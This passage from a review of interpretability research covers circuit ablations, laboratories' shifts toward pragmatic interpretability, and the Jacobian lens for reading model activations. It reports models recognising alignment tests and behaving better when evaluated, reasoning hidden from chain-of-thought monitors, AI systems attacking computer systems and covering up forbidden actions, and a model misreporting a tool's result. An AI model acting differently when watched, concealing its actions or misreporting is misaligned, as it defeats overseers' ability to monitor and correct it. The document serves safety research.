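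The researchers computed graphs for 200 examples of each operation in each model and looked for features that recurred. On examples they had set aside, they then removed the ten main features and measured the change in the probability of the model's top prediction. The table shows how much this change differed from the effect of removing random features in the same layers:

| Qwen-3 model | Write | Manage | Read |
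|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| 4 billion | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| 8 billion | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| 14 billion | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

In the smallest model, only the Manage circuit had a detectable effect. Two Gemma 3 models showed the same order. The lower figures for Write in the larger models don't necessarily mean that their circuits matter less. When the researchers removed 100 features instead of ten, the effect rose from 0.224 to 0.358 in the 8-billion-parameter model but hardly changed in the 4-billion-parameter model, so the larger model seems to spread the computation over more features.

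The researchers used the differences between these circuits to identify which operation had caused a failure, without training on labelled failures. Their method was right 76.2% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a language model given a record of the operations and 67.4% for a probe trained on the model's activations.

The lead over the language model is small, especially since the language model needs no transcoders or access to the internals of the model being studied. The result against the probe is more encouraging because it suggests that circuits can provide a useful signal that a simple classifier misses. *CodeCircuit* lacks this kind of comparison.

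With this method, a developer can identify which operation failed, but not why. The researchers traced circuits only on examples the models handled correctly, so the graphs show how each operation normally works. They also found that strengthening the Write and Read circuits was too fragile to use as a repair for the system.

The circuits do help explain normal operation. Write and Read share a group of late-layer features that belong to the underlying model rather than to the memory system built around it. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers copied these features' activations from one example into an unrelated one. Across 200 pairs of examples from the same operation, this changed the top prediction 110 times, but never to the answer from the other example. Copying control features from the same layers changed nothing. The shared features therefore seem to help the model use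 the text it has been given, rather than storing the answer themselves.

### Two laboratories change direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe this as working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress empirically. They consider a near-complete account of a model far out of reach, but they don't argue that others should stop reverse-engineering models.

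In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given shortly afterwards, Nanda described how Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. Researchers compared its activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of roughly 8%. The researchers needed to know which direction in the model's activations represented tests, but not how the model detected them.

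Nanda says that the team learned little in the first half of 2024, when it was trying to improve how well sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstructed activations, and learned more by testing them on tasks. SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but simple probes and steering methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

These results concern SAEs, but if they also hold for attribution graphs, graphs should be most useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for. Flagging faulty code has a known target, so the lack of a trained probe as a baseline matters especially there. The agent-memory result is a partial counterexample, because the circuits beat a probe at a task with a known target.

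A year later, the team that developed attribution graphs described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had focused mainly on understanding models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research likely to affect safety work within about 18 months, and to descriptions of model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

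One reason is that developers may be losing the ability to monitor models by reading what they write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team therefore wants methods that inspect a model's activations directly, including while the model is in use.

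Attribution graphs are poorly suited to this kind of monitoring. A graph explains one token, takes seconds or minutes to compute, and still needs someone to interpret it. Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The second reason is a growing need to investigate misbehaviour after it happens. According to Lindsey, AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Graphs fit this task better, because an investigation can focus on a few outputs important enough to justify hours of human work. But the graphs would still have to work on the particular output under investigation, because researchers can't choose an easier prompt.

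### The Jacobian lens

One alternative is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026. It lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. The older logit lens multiplies an intermediate activation by the unembedding matrix, as if it came from the last layer. This works badly in earlier layers, which represent information differently. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* corrects for the difference with one matrix per layer:

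$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \operatorname{softmax}\left( W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell) \right)$$

The derivative measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final layer at the same or a later position $t'$. The researchers average it over positions and 1,000 prompts. $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and "norm" is the usual normalisation before it.

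If pushing an activation in one direction raises the logit of "Texas" by 2 in one context, 1 in another and 0 in a third, the equally weighted average is 1. The lens uses this average in every context, so it captures how the direction generally affects the "Texas" logit rather than what it does on a particular prompt.

When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. In tests of the model's alignment, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model recognised the test. Removing these representations could lead to harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

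The removal experiments are evidence that the representations affect behaviour, but the lens leaves out most of the mechanism. On the Dallas prompt, it might show "Texas" at a middle layer, but not that "Dallas" had activated this representation, which attention heads had carried the information, or how "Texas" combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". The lens replaces all the later layers with a single matrix, so it can't separate the paths through them.

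Like the lens, an attribution graph makes the model linear, but it does so for only one prompt and keeps each feature's contribution separate. The lens averages over prompts to remove the specific way the model uses a concept in one context, while a circuit describes that use.

In return, the lens needs no transcoder, and once researchers have computed the matrices, they can apply them to any prompt. Two other limits are that the basic version covers only concepts that match a single token and that its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

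In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version called the J++ lens. The original gives every token position equal weight, including some whose derivatives are very noisy. The new version sorts activations into clusters, computes a matrix for each and combines the matrices using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor results. It also computes the derivatives differently and filters out spurious words. In preliminary tests, it more reliably found the intermediate concepts that models use in their reasoning. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it doesn't restore the missing steps.

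### The case for continuing

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by one of the OpenAI researchers who worked on weight-sparse transformers, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. It argues that mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to find out what is happening inside a model. It also cites progress in finding simpler, more faithful circuits, including in weight-sparse models.

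The argument for circuit tracing is strongest where several mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 reported its own answer instead of the tool's, the attribution graph gave evidence against a simple copying error. A developer trying to fix the behaviour would need to know this, because a copying error requires a different fix from a tendency to favour the model's own arithmetic over the tool's result.

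But this example needed only a partial graph of one output, not a full account of the model, so it supports keeping circuit tracing as a tool more than it supports the ambitious goal. Circuits in weight-sparse models are much more complete, but the evidence from them is limited because the models are small and expensive to train.

In the discussion of the DeepMind post, some researchers objected to choosing projects by their expected payoff, because scientists can rarely foresee how basic discoveries will be useful. Others replied that most progress comes from modest steps towards solving problems people already understand. The disagreement is partly about time, because circuit research that takes a decade to mature will help little with models that developers need to monitor now.

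It also depends on how hard circuits are to find. If Cammarata is right that people can already understand most neurons in very large models, circuit research may take much less time than the two laboratories assumed, because researchers could trace circuits without first training transcoders.
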